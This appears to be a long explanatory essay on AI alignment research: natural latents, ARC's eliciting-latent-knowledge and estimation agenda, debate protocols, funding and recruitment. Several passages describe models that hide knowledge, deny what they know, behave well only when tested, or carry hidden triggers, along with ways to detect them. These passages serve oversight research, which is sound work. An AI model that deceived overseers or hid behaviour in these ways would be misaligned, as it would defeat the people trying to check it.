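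If Alice's latent is natural, anyone who knows Bob's latent can work out hers. In the exact case, this is because the two parts of the gas are independent once the value of Bob's latent is fixed. Alice can still compute her latent from either part and always get the same answer. Independent quantities can always agree only if neither varies, so Alice's latent has just one possible value for each value of Bob's.

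Redundancy is also necessary for the guarantee. Bob can use either $X_1$ or $X_2$ as his latent, since each trivially meets the mediation condition. Alice's latent therefore has to follow from $X_1$ alone and from $X_2$ alone, which is what redundancy means.

The result survives small errors. Wentworth and Lorell consider a coin of unknown bias that someone flips 1,000 times, then another 1,000. The bias explains any connection between the two batches, so it mediates exactly. Which side came up more often is nearly redundant, because the two batches usually agree unless the coin is close to fair. The second batch leaves about 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the majority in the first. The theorem then limits how much uncertainty remains for someone who knows only the bias:

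$$H(\Lambda' \mid \Lambda) \le \epsilon_{\mathrm{med}} + 2\epsilon_{\mathrm{red}} \approx 0 + 2 \times 0.058 \approx 0.12 \text{ bits}$$

Here $\Lambda'$ is the majority side and $\Lambda$ the bias.

The guarantee depends on strong assumptions. Alice and Bob must agree on their predictions and on how to divide the world into observables, and many pairs of observables have no natural latent. A participant in the discussion of *Natural Latents* noted that the theorems can fail when the agents' predictions agree only approximately. A commenter on the earlier *Natural Latents: The Math* added that nobody knows which environments and agents produce many natural latents. The theorem also doesn't show where to find a given concept inside a network.

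### Sixteen months on one conjecture

Wentworth and Lorell had been using two definitions of a natural latent. The theorem above uses the stricter, "deterministic" one, under which either observable almost settles the latent's value. Under the looser, "stochastic" one, the second observable adds almost no information about the latent once you know the first, but the latent's value may still be uncertain. One reader gave an example in which the latent is temperature and the observables are whether a mirror fogs up and whether skin has goose pimples. If both react at about the same temperature, you learn little more by checking the second, but you still don't know the exact temperature. You do know whether it is above or below that point, and this simpler fact is a deterministic natural latent.

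They conjectured that whenever an approximate stochastic latent exists, a deterministic one also exists whose error is only a fixed multiple larger. In April 2025, *$500 Bounty Problem* offered outsiders money for a proof, and they then spent most of the next four months working on the problem themselves. That August they announced a proof in *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* (∃ means "there exists"). They called the problem a severe bottleneck and expected the result to support nearly all their later work. Readers congratulated them, including one who had begun to doubt that the agenda was making progress.

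In *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent*, Alfred Harwood and Jeremy Gillen (2026) recount that they started working through the proof for practice and found a fatal flaw after about 20 hours. They needed several more days to be sure. When they reported the flaw, they were told that similar counterexamples had turned up before but had looked like numerical errors. The theorem about Alice and Bob was unaffected because it doesn't depend on the conjecture.

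Harwood and Gillen then tried to prove the conjecture themselves. By January 2026 they had almost proved it for the special case in which each observable has two equally likely values. Their numerical searches never found a deterministic error more than about 1.82 times the stochastic one. They guessed that an automated prover might solve the problem within a year or two.

It took seven months. In *Redux*, Lorell (2026) describes spending about a month trying different ways to have language models write a proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step. The resulting proof shows that the deterministic error is at most 1,771 times the stochastic error. Within two months, commenters working with AI models cut this factor to 698 and then to 96, and one extended the result to any number of observables. Another researcher had tried much the same thing with a different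 model and given up, because the model had found and repaired flaws dozens of times and he couldn't tell how much of the argument was real.

Lean can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but people still have to check that the statement is the one they meant. In this case, somebody had independently written the conjecture in Lean, without AI help, before Lorell published, and the proof covers that version too. This is a more reliable check than the 2025 proof got from its readers.

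The proof has added little understanding so far. Lorell had not studied its details closely and declined to write it out in prose. He and others want a constant much closer to 2, partly because a tighter proof would probably show more about why the conjecture holds. One of the people improving the bound did not think the problem particularly important to the wider agenda and treated it as a fun challenge.

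The episode only partly fits the distinction between serial and parallel work. The conjecture held up two researchers for months, and a bounty didn't speed them up. But because the conjecture was stated exactly, strangers could find the flaw, and later improve the bound, without learning the rest of the agenda. The earlier steps, from Quine's puzzle to a definition worth proving things about, had no exact statement that strangers could work on.

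### Why newcomers take so long to contribute

Much of the delay comes from how much background newcomers need. Following the natural latents proofs requires probability theory, information theory and a graphical notation for how variables depend on each other. Other parts of agent foundations draw on different mathematics and on philosophy. In *About this wiki*, Altair explains that he set out his agenda as linked pages because the field has no settled framework and combines several disciplines, which makes it hard to present in a clear order. A newcomer may first have to decide which researcher's description of the problem to believe, whereas someone entering interpretability in 2023 could pick a problem from Nanda's graded list.

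Even a finished theorem takes work to understand. The post *Stability of natural latents in information theoretic terms* gives a new proof of Wentworth and Lorell's main theorem, and its author worked out the proof as an exercise to understand the original. Exercises like this help other readers and may catch mistakes, but they don't make progress on the agenda's own problem.

Theorists also seldom have an experiment that could settle a disagreement. If two of them disagree about whether natural latents are the right way to define a concept, a correct proof by one may not persuade the other. Newcomers therefore get little feedback except from the few people who already know the subject, and those people can be wrong for a long time, as the failed proof showed.

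AI provers could relieve part of this shortage. In early 2025 Alex Altair tried to hire contractors to write two known theorems in Lean, and concluded that it would cost far more than it was worth. A year and a half later, Lorell produced a new and much harder theorem in about a month of work with language models. If this becomes routine, a newcomer will be able to check a proof without asking an expert, but may still need one to judge definitions. Resolution, a new nonprofit for alignment theory, suggests that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics, and its founders think current models are much worse at this than the best human researchers.

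### MIRI, Dovetail and Iliad

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has the longest record in the field. It made agent foundations its main focus in 2013, while also trying to help the young alignment field outside MIRI get off to a good start. From 2017 to 2020 it prioritized new engineering-heavy projects, and in 2024 it made policy and communications its top focus. It said it had become increasingly pessimistic about solving alignment in time, and relatively more hopeful about governments agreeing to halt frontier AI development.

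The agent foundations team left MIRI that year. MIRI had considered giving the team a different focus, or making it an independent group with its own restricted funding under MIRI's sponsorship. It praised the team's work but decided to part ways because it doubted the work would bring significant results soon enough. In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*, team member Abram Demski (2024) wrote that he had been out of a job for a little over a month and had no new funding. The decision process, then grant and job applications, had used up much of his research time that year.

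An employee who commented on MIRI's 2025 fundraiser, speaking personally, still considered the team a clear success for its time, because many of its ideas had become basic to discussions of agency. That may well be true, but it is a claim about influence, and nobody can tell from MIRI's history how much each person who joined sped up the research.

*Report & retrospective on the Dovetail fellowship* (Altair, 2025) gives more exact figures for Altair's fellowship. He received 14 applications, interviewed four people and accepted three. A participant from one of his earlier projects joined them. Over three months, the four fellows worked about 1,000 hours in total, or roughly six weeks of full-time work each. They earned $25 an hour from a $60,000 grant.

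They produced four explanations of existing research, two posts with small original results and two opinion pieces, but no papers. Altair says they had no results to put in a paper yet. Bringing people up to speed had taken about three months, as it had in his previous project with a mostly different group. Comparable programs publish papers, but he thinks these come mainly from projects where someone can train a small model and report whatever happens, or from leaders who already have a body of research to draw on. He also blamed his own inexperience. He had not produced a research result in three years, and he couldn't keep up with four fellows on four separate topics.

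He extended the fellowship by four months, hoping that the same people would now get results. The next round, led by Altair and Harwood, allowed more time from the start. Dovetail (2025) offered roughly four to six people ten weeks, with a possible extension to a full year, under a grant from the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a British public funder. The round produced more talks than Dovetail could fit into one day, including one that extends a published result on when a capable agent must contain a model of the world. So a longer stay seems to help, although a talk is weaker evidence than a result that other researchers use.

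Iliad, a series of conferences for theoretical alignment research, instead lets existing theorists find each other and show their work. Wentworth and Lorell wrote an early paper on natural latents for it in 2024, and Wentworth has called it one of the few places where alignment research is heading in the right direction. A few days of talks can start a collaboration, but they can't replace the months of supervision that Altair's fellows needed. Attendance is also a poor guide to how many people stay in the field.

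### The charge of detachment

Critics, some of them theorists themselves, argue that this work has little contact with the systems companies are building. Resolution observes that no existing alignment theory nonprofit has yet affected how developers train the largest models. In an online dispute over Wentworth's low opinion of mainstream alignment research, another theorist argued that people who reject the mainstream approach have to demonstrate a better one. He saw experiments as a check against fooling oneself with elegant ideas.

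Defenders give two answers. First, they accept that experimental work is useful but think it already has so many people that the next researcher adds more in theory, and that alignment will fail without better foundations anyway. Second, studying today's networks may mean studying the wrong thing. You could describe a pocket calculator completely in terms of its transistors and still not learn arithmetic. On this view, someone has to work out what goals and concepts are before anyone can recognize them in a network.

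The calculator comparison is a good reason to have some theorists, but it offers no way to tell good theory from bad. Natural latents are easier to evaluate than most work in the field. Wentworth and Lorell note that stochastic natural latents are fairly easy to look for in data, by searching for three variables, each of which explains the connection between the other two. If such searches of trained networks regularly found concepts that people recognize, critics would have much less to object to. Finding nothing useful would remove much of the reason to pursue the agenda.

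### Why so few people do this work

Soares stresses that the work is serial. This explains the slow progress much better than it explains the small number of researchers, since different people can pursue separate approaches at the same time. Altair says his agenda has far more problems than he could ever work on himself, and each of his four fellows had their own topic.

Lack of money explains some of it. Altair was impressed by his applicants and wished he could fund more of them, and Demski wanted to continue but had no salary. But MIRI closed its team for reasons other than running out of money. According to an automatic summary posted under its 2024 end-of-year update, it had reserves for about two years. Altair's fellows also worked fewer hours than he had budgeted for.

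More money may soon be available. Resolution, whose interests include agent foundations, hopes to raise an initial $100 million to $150 million and to have 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years. Its founders say a shortage of experienced researchers already limits how quickly the field can spend money. They do not plan to hire people who still need substantial mentoring, and they admit that hiring experienced researchers may leave beginners with fewer opportunities.

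Mentoring therefore looks like the tighter limit on newcomers. Altair turned some applicants away because their interests were too far from his, and others because they were too advanced for him to help. Neither reason implies that the agenda had no use for them. More mentors with different specialties could have taken at least some of these people, if there had been money to pay them.

Doubt about the agenda seems to matter even more, because it affects who becomes a mentor. MIRI had money, experienced staff and more than a decade of work, and still gave up its agent foundations team. Its reason also depends on the research being slow. If foundations take fifteen years and powerful AI arrives in five, someone could think the research is excellent and still leave it. Longer timelines would weaken that argument a great deal, and faster proofs a little.

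This makes it especially harmful to the field when experienced theorists lose their posts. A year's salary for someone like Demski funds a year of research and retains someone who could supervise two or three beginners. Funding only the beginners would have left Altair with more projects than he could follow.

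## Eliciting latent knowledge and debate: a theoretical core with experiments around it

Theorists in agent foundations have few experiments that could prove them wrong. In ELK and debate, a few theorists work on a central question while many other people run related experiments. The experimenters can do most of their work without understanding the theory in detail, but they speed up the agenda only if their results change what the theorists do next.

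### From an honest reporter to an estimate

ARC's 2021 report asked for a way to train a reporter that correctly reports whether the diamond is in the vault. ARC's later *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* proposes a less direct method, which starts by explaining why the predictor predicts that the cameras will show the diamond on ordinary days, when nobody has touched it. If the predictor later makes the same prediction for a different reason, such as tampering, a detector raises an alarm. This method doesn't require translating the predictor's concepts into human ones.

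The plan requires a mathematical definition of a reason. ARC therefore worked on formalizing the presumption of independence, which means treating two quantities as unrelated until someone points out a connection. Mathematicians use it to argue that there are infinitely many pairs of primes that differ by two, like 11 and 13, which nobody has proved. ARC calls arguments of this kind heuristic explanations. In an interview with Filan (2023), ARC's Mark Xu discussed the hope that formalizing them would let researchers define an anomaly.

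An algorithm, not a person, would use these explanations to predict the network's behavior, so an explanation could be as large as the network and just as hard to read. ARC's *Competing with sampling* illustrates the benefit with a catastrophe that happens only when three independent conditions hold, each with a probability of one in a million. Seeing the catastrophe once just by running the network would take about $10^{18}$ runs, but someone who knew the network's structure could estimate the probability of each condition separately, with about three million runs in total, and multiply the three estimates.

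ARC first tried to estimate the probability of rare events in language models. ARC's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* compared ways to estimate the chance that a small model would rank a particular word as the most likely next one. One method, importance sampling, looked for inputs that tend to produce the word and then corrected for having favored them. ARC's own method extrapolated from the model's activations. Importance sampling did better, although *Low probability estimation* reports that methods using the model's internals still beat plain sampling. The team then moved to theory about simpler networks.

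In 2025 ARC gave this theory a specific target, the matching sampling principle. It conjectures that for every type of network $M$ there is an estimator $G$ that satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}_c\big[(G(\theta,\pi,c,\varepsilon) - \mathbb{E}_x[M_\theta(c,x)])^2\big] \le \varepsilon^2\, \mathbb{E}_c\big[\mathrm{Var}_x[M_\theta(c,x)]\big]$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the network's weights, $x$ for a random input, $c$ for a randomly chosen question about the network and $\pi$ for an explanation not much longer than the weights. Without $c$, the explanation could simply contain the answer. The estimator is allowed about as much time as $1/\varepsilon^2$ runs of the network. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.1, that is about 100 runs, and the estimator's typical error must be no larger than that of an average over 100 runs.

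The estimator must also be "mechanistic", which ARC admits it can't define formally. Roughly, this means the estimator can't extrapolate from the cases it has examined to the ones it hasn't. Suppose a network has about a million possible inputs, and the explanation of the network gives no reason to expect an average output other than zero. The estimator runs the network on 100 inputs, and the output is 1 each time. Sampling would put the average at 1, but a mechanistic estimator would put it at about 0.0001, because it would count those 100 outputs as 1 and keep the estimated average for the remaining inputs at zero. This seems unreasonable for an ordinary network, but it makes more sense for a model that may behave well on every test because it can tell when it is being tested.

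### What ARC has solved so far

Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) solved one case in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*. A multilayer perceptron (MLP) is a simple network in which each neuron feeds every neuron in the next layer. Their algorithm uses the weights of a particular MLP to estimate its average output without running it on any input.

It starts from the known distribution of inputs and works out, layer by layer, the neurons' averages, how pairs of them vary together, and similar measures for larger groups. These measures are called cumulants. Including larger groups makes the estimate more accurate but takes more computation. For a network with $n$ neurons in each layer, the time needed to reach a small error $\varepsilon$ is

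$$\text{sampling: } O\!\left(\frac{n^2}{\varepsilon^2}\right) \qquad \text{cumulants: } O\!\left(\frac{n}{\varepsilon^2}\right)$$

The proof covers networks with a fixed number of layers whose neurons compute polynomials. The formulas also leave out constant factors, so they don't imply that the method is 256 times faster at a width of 256. In experiments at that width, with four hidden layers and a more common type of neuron, the method beat sampling across computing budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude, sometimes by a factor of over 100. Its advantage grew as the events became rarer, which is useful for studying rare catastrophes.

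But the networks had random weights, so they had learned nothing and contained no plans or deception to find. ARC hopes to start from random networks and update the explanation with each step of training. In 2025 it reported substantial progress on two-layer networks in which only the second layer is trained, but not a full solution.

### Obstacles, and ARC's reply

A theorist who worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025 left very skeptical of the full plan. His main worry was that some facts about a network have no explanation inside it. GPT-2 follows "Barack" with "Obama" because of events in the world, so an explanation of GPT-2 has to take this pattern as given. But an explanation that also takes "the model behaves well when asked to" as given would be useless for finding deception. He did not see how to decide which patterns an explanation should be allowed to take as given.

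He also expected the search for explanations to waste effort. A model might know that apples fall and that the moon orbits the earth without knowing that gravity explains both. An algorithm rewarded for good explanations could use up its budget rediscovering Newton's theory and never reach the parts of the model that matter for deception.

Anomaly detection could also raise false alarms. Suppose an AI system guarding the diamond fights off a robber's swarm of tiny robots with its own swarm, which never happened in training. The diamond is safe, but for an unusual reason, so a detector might react as it would to tampering. Estimating the probability of rare events could fail too. A model might behave well until it sees the prime factors of a certain huge number that nobody can yet factor. Those factors would be so unlikely to appear in any realistic set of test inputs that even a perfect estimate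 of the chance of bad behavior would be too small to train against.

ARC answered some of this in 2026. It no longer treats any fact about a purely computational system as given. For example, it now thinks an estimator should be able to work out from a chess network's weights how much losing the queen reduces the network's chance of winning. Only facts about the input data may come from observation. ARC's Michael Winer justifies this on the grounds that training may have shaped a model to fool its developers, whereas nobody has shaped the data that way. ARC also wants a single explanation about as large as the network, so it no longer has to decide which behaviors to explain.

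The reply draws a clearer distinction, but ARC acknowledges that it also makes the plan more ambitious. The reply is still theoretical, because ARC has not explained any realistic trained network in this way. Winer writes that ARC doesn't fully understand a single non-trivial example of turning a network's learned structure into a usable explanation, and that continued failure to find one would be "a huge red flag".

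The reply also leaves the problem with anomaly detection largely unresolved. Winer says nobody has turned the idea into a well-defined conjecture, and he doubts that anyone at ARC can explain how it would work. The part of the research closest to the original diamond problem is now mostly on hold.

The former researcher's experience also suggests that this theoretical core can absorb new people only slowly. Shortly after joining, he volunteered to write public explanations of the agenda. More than a year later, he still couldn't describe it in a way that sounded right to Christiano and Xu, and he kept postponing the work. He was employed full time and could ask them questions, whereas outsiders at that time had much less to go on, partly because those explanations did not exist.

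### Experiments on models that know more than they say

Other researchers took up latent knowledge in language models, where anyone with an open model could run an experiment. Collin Burns and colleagues introduced contrast-consistent search in 2022. They turned each question into a pair of statements, one answering yes and the other no, and trained a probe on the model's activations without telling it which was true. The probe gives each statement a probability, $p(x^+)$ for yes and $p(x^-)$ for no, and training minimizes

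$$\big[p(x^+) - (1 - p(x^-))\big]^2 + \min\{p(x^+),\, p(x^-)\}^2$$

The first term is small if the two probabilities add up to one. The second is small if one of them is close to zero, which prevents the probe from answering 50% every time. On average, the probe was about four percentage points more accurate than asking the models directly.

But features other than truth can also satisfy this formula. Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind added one of two irrelevant words, such as "banana" or "shed", to the end of each prompt, and the probe often learned to detect which word they had added. They also proved that probes for arbitrary features can achieve the lowest possible score. A probe that acted as a human simulator could achieve it too, because a person's mistaken beliefs can also be consistent.

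Alex Mallen, Nora Belrose and colleagues came closer to the core problem in 2023 with "quirky" language models. They trained models to answer correctly except when the name Bob appeared in the prompt, where the models made systematic mistakes, such as getting the first digit of a sum wrong. The team then trained probes on prompts with the name Alice, where the model answered correctly, and tested them on prompts with the name Bob. The best method recovered 89% of the gap between the model's performance for Alice and for Bob, and 75% on questions harder than those used for training.

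Bob can stand for a person whom the cameras fool, so the experiment tests whether a probe trained on reliable answers keeps tracking the truth when the model's answer doesn't. This is still easier than ELK, because the researchers knew every answer and the models already contained a human-readable version of the truth, having learned to answer correctly for Alice. A predictor that represents a robbery in concepts no person has might not contain such a version.

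In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) later used the same kind of models to test anomaly detection. They trained detectors on normal behavior, using many combinations of internal features and scoring rules, and measured how well they flagged cases that differed from it. Detectors worked very well on some tasks, but none worked on every task. This is a reason for caution about simple detectors, but it is weaker evidence about ARC's proposal, because these detectors measured how unusual the activations looked without using an explanation of the model's behavior.

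In 2025 Bartosz Cywiński and colleagues trained models to use knowledge while denying that they had it. One model gave hints about a secret word but would not say it. Another adapted its replies to the user's gender but denied knowing the user's gender. A separate AI system then tried to discover the secret. One of the most effective techniques was to write the first words of the model's reply and have the model continue from there. Methods that read the model's internals, including SAEs, also helped.

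This is a useful test of auditing, because models may well hide things that their developers would recognize immediately, but ELK is about cases in which people could not recognize the right answer. The secrets were also short ones that the researchers had planted. Tricking a model into saying a word it already uses doesn't require translating between its concepts and human ones.

All this work is easy to divide, since one team can plant a new kind of secret while another builds a better probe. But it has had little visible effect on ARC's theory. ARC attributes its recent progress to concrete estimation problems, such as random networks, and not to these experiments. The experiments can still be useful, because a developer could use a good probe even if it lacks a worst-case guarantee, but their growth is weak evidence of progress on ELK as ARC defined it.

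### A repair for debate

Debate's core problem is that an honest debater can't always refute a convoluted argument. Beth Barnes, Christiano and colleagues reported this in 2020 after seeing it in debates between people. Neither side could find the false step, so the honest debater could only object vaguely, and the judge had no good reason to believe the objection. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

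In Jonah Brown-Cohen and Geoffrey Irving's prover-estimator debate, which Arb Research lists among the outputs of 2025, one debater, the prover, breaks a claim into smaller ones that would together support it. The other, the estimator, gives each smaller claim a probability. The prover then picks one of these claims and argues that its probability is too high or too low. The debate continues on that claim in the same way until it reaches one simple enough for the judge to check.

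Suppose the prover offers an argument with 100 steps, one of which is false, and the estimator can't tell which. It can give each step a 99% probability. If the steps are independent, the whole argument has a 37% chance of being sound ($0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$), so the estimator can express its doubt without finding the flaw. If a dishonest prover can't find the flaw either, it can't gain by attacking the probability of any particular step.

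The same example shows where the protocol could fail. If the right probability for each step were 99.9%, the argument would have about a 90% chance of being sound, so a difference too small to notice in a single step would reverse the verdict. Brown-Cohen and Irving therefore assume that the argument is stable, meaning roughly that small errors in the smaller claims do not change the conclusion much. Under that assumption, an honest debater can win without far more computation than its opponent.

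The theorem thus replaces the problem with a narrower one. A developer now needs to know whether the questions that matter for safety have stable arguments, and whether AI systems can learn to find those arguments. A complexity theorist could study the first part without knowing much about language models, but the second part needs experiments.

### Debates in front of judges

Most experiments on debate have instead tested whether it helps a judge who knows less than the debaters. Researchers usually give the debaters a long story and ask the judge a question about it without showing the judge the full text. In 2022 Alicia Parrish and colleagues found that short debates written by people did not help human judges. In 2023 Julian Michael and colleagues let people debate at greater length, and judges chose the right answer 84% of the time, compared with 74% when a single adviser argued for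 an answer that might be wrong.

In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues replaced the human debaters with language models. The debates raised human judges' accuracy from 60% without help to 88%, and the accuracy of weaker models acting as judges from 48% to 76%. Making the debaters more persuasive also made the judges more accurate, which is encouraging because training would probably make debaters more persuasive anyway.

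Zachary Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind then tested model judges on a wider range of tasks, including mathematics, programming and questions about images. Judges did better with debate than with a single adviser assigned to argue for a random answer. Compared with letting the judge answer alone, debate clearly helped only in the reading tasks, where the debaters could see a text that the judge couldn't. Results on the other tasks were mixed.

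The reading experiments mostly test whether debate helps a judge who hasn't read a story but can check quotations from it. Debate is supposed to help a judge who is less capable than the debaters, and who may read the whole argument and still not be able to follow it. The experiments also used ordinary language models, sometimes with extra selection for persuasiveness, rather than systems trained until they had mastered the debate game. So they support the basic idea that opposing arguments can inform a judge, but they hardly test whether obfuscated arguments would win or whether important arguments are stable.

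An experiment closer to the theory would train a prover to mislead and an estimator to resist being misled, on questions whose answers the researchers know. The researchers could then lengthen the arguments and see when the estimator fails. Several groups could run versions of this on different tasks. Each would need someone who knows the theorem well enough to tell whether a failure contradicts it or only reflects poor training.

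### Paying specialists to join

The UK AI Security Institute broke its safety case for debate into smaller problems partly so it could offer them to such specialists. To attract people who had no other reason to work on alignment, it opened the Alignment Project in July 2025, a fund with about £15 million and grants of up to £1 million. The fund covered complexity theory, game theory, learning theory, cryptography and cognitive science, as well as more familiar alignment topics such as interpretability.

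In February 2026 the British government said the fund totalled £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, and announced the first grants, to about 60 projects in eight countries. It planned a second round for that summer. Even if the first round used the whole fund, the average grant would be about £450,000, enough to pay for a small team for a year or two.

The number of projects shows that the institute could find enough proposals worth funding across many fields, but not that the projects will fit together. Academic grants of this size rarely produce their main results within eight months. One early result is the paper by Wu and colleagues, which the fund supported. That was a good use of the money, but ARC had been working on these methods since 2022, so the paper is better evidence that the fund can support an existing core of research than that it can turn a complexity theorist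 with no interest in alignment into a contributor.

A better test will be whether specialists who are new to the field solve problems from the institute's list, and whether the institute then changes its safety case. If a theorist proved that many important questions have no stable arguments, the institute would need to abandon or repair that protocol. If a theorem doesn't change the safety case, it may still be good mathematics, but the subproblem was probably not well chosen.

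### A core problem with a score

Outside researchers can now work on part of ARC's theory without first learning the rest. Winer calls the search for new estimators "extremely parallelizable". One academic could extend the work on MLPs to transformers while another studies a type of system from physics. ARC says it still learns something important from each new case.

In May 2026 ARC opened one of these problems to the public. Contestants write a program that reads the weights of a random MLP and predicts its average output within a fixed computing budget. According to AIcrowd, which runs the contest with ARC, the score is the squared error, reduced by up to half for programs that use less of the budget. Contestants may use any method, including plain sampling. ARC strongly expects mechanistic methods to win, so a win for another method would be evidence against its view.

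The contest targets a known weakness, because ARC's method breaks down as networks get deeper. Wu and colleagues conjecture that its relative error is at most proportional to

$$\left(\frac{L}{n}\right)^{K}$$

for $L$ hidden layers, $n$ neurons in each layer and cumulants up to order $K$. In June the contest moved from 8 layers to 32, at the same width of 256, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* (2026). With $K = 3$, the conjectured limit on the error becomes 64 times larger. The budget grew in proportion to the depth, and by a rough calculation it would pay for about 65,000 ordinary runs of each network.

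Unlike in the ELK prize, a computer scores every entry, and contestants can see how they are doing and try again. The organizers planned to run the final entries on new networks, so that programs tuned to the public ones would have no advantage. They scheduled the results for October 1, 2026.

An entry can achieve a low error without improving ARC's understanding. A contestant might win by adjusting constants, or with code written by a language model that nobody understands. ARC therefore set aside part of its prize pool of more than $150,000 for the ideas behind the entries. ARC's *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* offer $10,000 in the first phase and $20,000 in the second for the method that most improves ARC's understanding, awarded at ARC's discretion. ARC still has to read the explanations, but only for entries that already perform well.

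Contestants have taken over some of that reading. In August, one of them used language models to help survey the methods others had described on the contest's forum. The updated survey, *A Technique Census of Phase 1* (jamesrahenry, 2026), covers 14 more write-ups and lists open mathematical questions. Its compiler asked the contestants for corrections, and ARC hasn't endorsed it. But a survey like this could save ARC's few researchers many hours, and it lets later contestants build on earlier ideas. Entrants to the ELK prize had nothing comparable until that contest had ended.

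Most of ARC's agenda is not yet in this form. Winer says the work on real input data currently requires too much background to hand to outsiders, although he thinks ARC could separate out some pieces with more effort. He thinks the most neglected part is the question of what behavior to train for, which requires a strong grasp of ARC's methods and a decent knowledge of alignment more generally. Few people have both. Anomaly detection can't be handed out until someone states the problem. An outside researcher has begun to try in *MAD Agenda*, which proposes mathematical conjectures about it, and he plans to look for collaborators once he has made progress on defining the problems.

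ARC intends to grow. Christiano returned as executive director in 2026, and in *Returning to ARC* he gives it about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals in time. He is fairly confident that the behavior of neural networks has explanations of the kind ARC wants, but he thinks finding one is more likely than not to be much harder than training the network. If the plan is going to fail, he sees a significant chance that ARC will find out within six to twelve months, because its claims are now specific enough to test. A newcomer to ARC therefore risks a year or so on a long shot, whereas a theorist in agent foundations might spend a decade before learning that their plan fails.

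## Headcounts and studies of problem choice: whether easily divided work draws people from critical work

Few newcomers are ready to work on theory like ARC's, and most train in experimental agendas instead. Some of them could probably never have contributed to theory. Others may have been displaced, meaning that they do easily divided work but would otherwise have done something more important. The number displaced matters to funders. If it is tiny, another fifty fellowships in interpretability or evaluations would draw almost no one away from theory, but if it is large, they could draw away many people who would have contributed to it.

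### Wentworth's argument

In December 2024 John Wentworth, one of the two theorists behind natural latents, claimed in *The Field of AI Alignment* that most of the field works on problems because they are easy. He calls this streetlighting, after the joke about a drunk who lost his keys in the park but searches under a streetlight because he can see there. Wentworth takes the claim as given, linking to earlier essays that argue for it, and asks how the field came to work this way.

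Wentworth's first explanation is selection. In his example, two new graduates, Alice and Bob, each spend a few months on a problem. Alice chooses ELK, learns why it is hard, correctly concludes that she is getting nowhere and moves to technical governance. Bob chooses debate and produces some small but tangible results, which Wentworth thinks bring nobody closer to solving a likely bottleneck. Bob carries on because he feels he is making progress and his funders can see results, which are much easier to measure than whether his work makes human survival more likely. When this happens across a whole field, most people end up working on easy problems. Wentworth points out that this would happen even if the easy problems were the right ones to work on.

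AI companies select views about alignment in a similar way. Wentworth imagines a chief executive who wants to build AGI first and also needs a safety strategy. One respected adviser thinks alignment is so difficult that nobody should race. Another holds a view that someone could stretch to permit racing. The executive adopts the second view, and a version that favors racing even more spreads through the company.

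Wentworth thinks many people turn away from a hard problem before they have properly tried it. In his example, Carol is interested in eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). She notices that tampering with sensors could make a failure undetectable, and briefly wonders whether anyone could solve the problem without relying on accurate sensors at all. Wentworth sees this as her first thought about the core of ELK. Within seconds, she sees no starting point and turns back, almost by reflex, to something easier. Afterwards, she may justify this by adding a simplifying assumption, or by saying that her work will help near-term AI systems, which can then solve the harder problems. Usually she never considers whether the switch needs justifying, because the people around her treat her work as useful.

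Recruitment then brings more people in Carol's position into the field. According to Wentworth, most newcomers had come through student clubs for effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. The clubs attracted fairly typical science and engineering undergraduates, who he thought lacked the technical background to see how to approach the hardest problems.

He would instead recruit people with roughly the technical knowledge of a physics postdoc, whatever their degree (his own is an undergraduate one). After trying to train people himself, he concluded that nothing replaces years of technical study. In the discussion of *The Field of AI Alignment*, he explained that he values physicists mostly for the large stock of applied mathematics they know, because people usually start on a hard problem by noticing that it resembles a familiar one and borrowing the tools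 that worked there. He would also like the recruits to form a community largely separate from the existing field, with more venues like the Iliad conference, so that their colleagues encourage work on the core problems.

Of Wentworth's characters, only Carol is clearly a case of displacement. Alice gave the hard problem a fair try and left because she made no progress, and she would have left even if nobody had been working on debate. Bob is displaced only if he could have done something more important, and Wentworth doesn't say what that would have been. Making easy work less attractive might therefore help Carol, but not Alice, who needed more preparation or a better idea.

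### Replies from the field

Leo Gao, then a researcher at OpenAI, accused Wentworth of the nirvana fallacy, rejecting something useful because it falls short of an ideal. He compared the argument to language researchers' old claim that neural networks only matched patterns and that research on them made no progress toward real understanding. The networks did have serious weaknesses, but researchers were making progress. Gao estimates that at least 90% of the papers at a leading machine learning conference are useless for building AGI, yet AI has advanced alarmingly fast. So a large amount of poor work, produced under bad incentives, doesn't show that a field lacks good work.

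Wentworth accepted that most work in any field is poor, but complained that in alignment the most popular work is poor too. Gao answered that popularity had been just as bad a guide in AI capabilities, where many academics disliked GPT-2 and hardly anyone noticed an early paper on how performance improves with scale. The comparison is limited, because researchers who had ignored scaling could later see that larger models worked better. A neglected good idea in alignment theory gets no such demonstration, so the field may take much longer to correct its mistake.

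Wentworth and Gao also disagreed less than it first seemed. Wentworth doesn't usually count interpretability as part of the work he was criticizing. In his replies on *The Field of AI Alignment*, he said that interpretability might be on track to handle the core problems if the field had about ten times as long as it seems to have. But he considered Gao's other examples, including scalable oversight and experiments that deliberately produce deceptive models, basically useless for aligning AI systems much smarter than people, though some might persuade politicians to take the risks seriously.

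Another commenter doubted that people avoid hard problems, because anyone who points out an important new difficulty earns respect. This commenter thought about 90% of the alignment researchers they knew did work that looked good in relation to the main problem. But someone who had met between 100 and 200 people in the field over two years reported that the vast majority were doing comfortable, tractable things. Both may be right about the people they knew, since the first commenter mostly knew people around Redwood, METR and ARC, and expected researchers elsewhere to be worse.

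The field may also reward people for naming a hard problem but not for working on it. A post that describes a new obstacle can earn praise within a week, while a researcher who spends four years trying to remove it may have nothing to show for most of that time. One participant in the discussion noted that funders struggle to choose whom to support when outsiders can't recognize good work for years.

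Other replies defended the experimental work itself. An organizer of Iliad, a conference Wentworth had praised, called debate vitally important and thought that frightening demonstrations of model behavior probably influence policy much more than long essays on theory. Another commenter thought Alice had given up on ELK too soon, because objections about the worst case don't rule out a patchwork of imperfect methods that works well enough. If that is right, Bob's work on debate may not be streetlighting.

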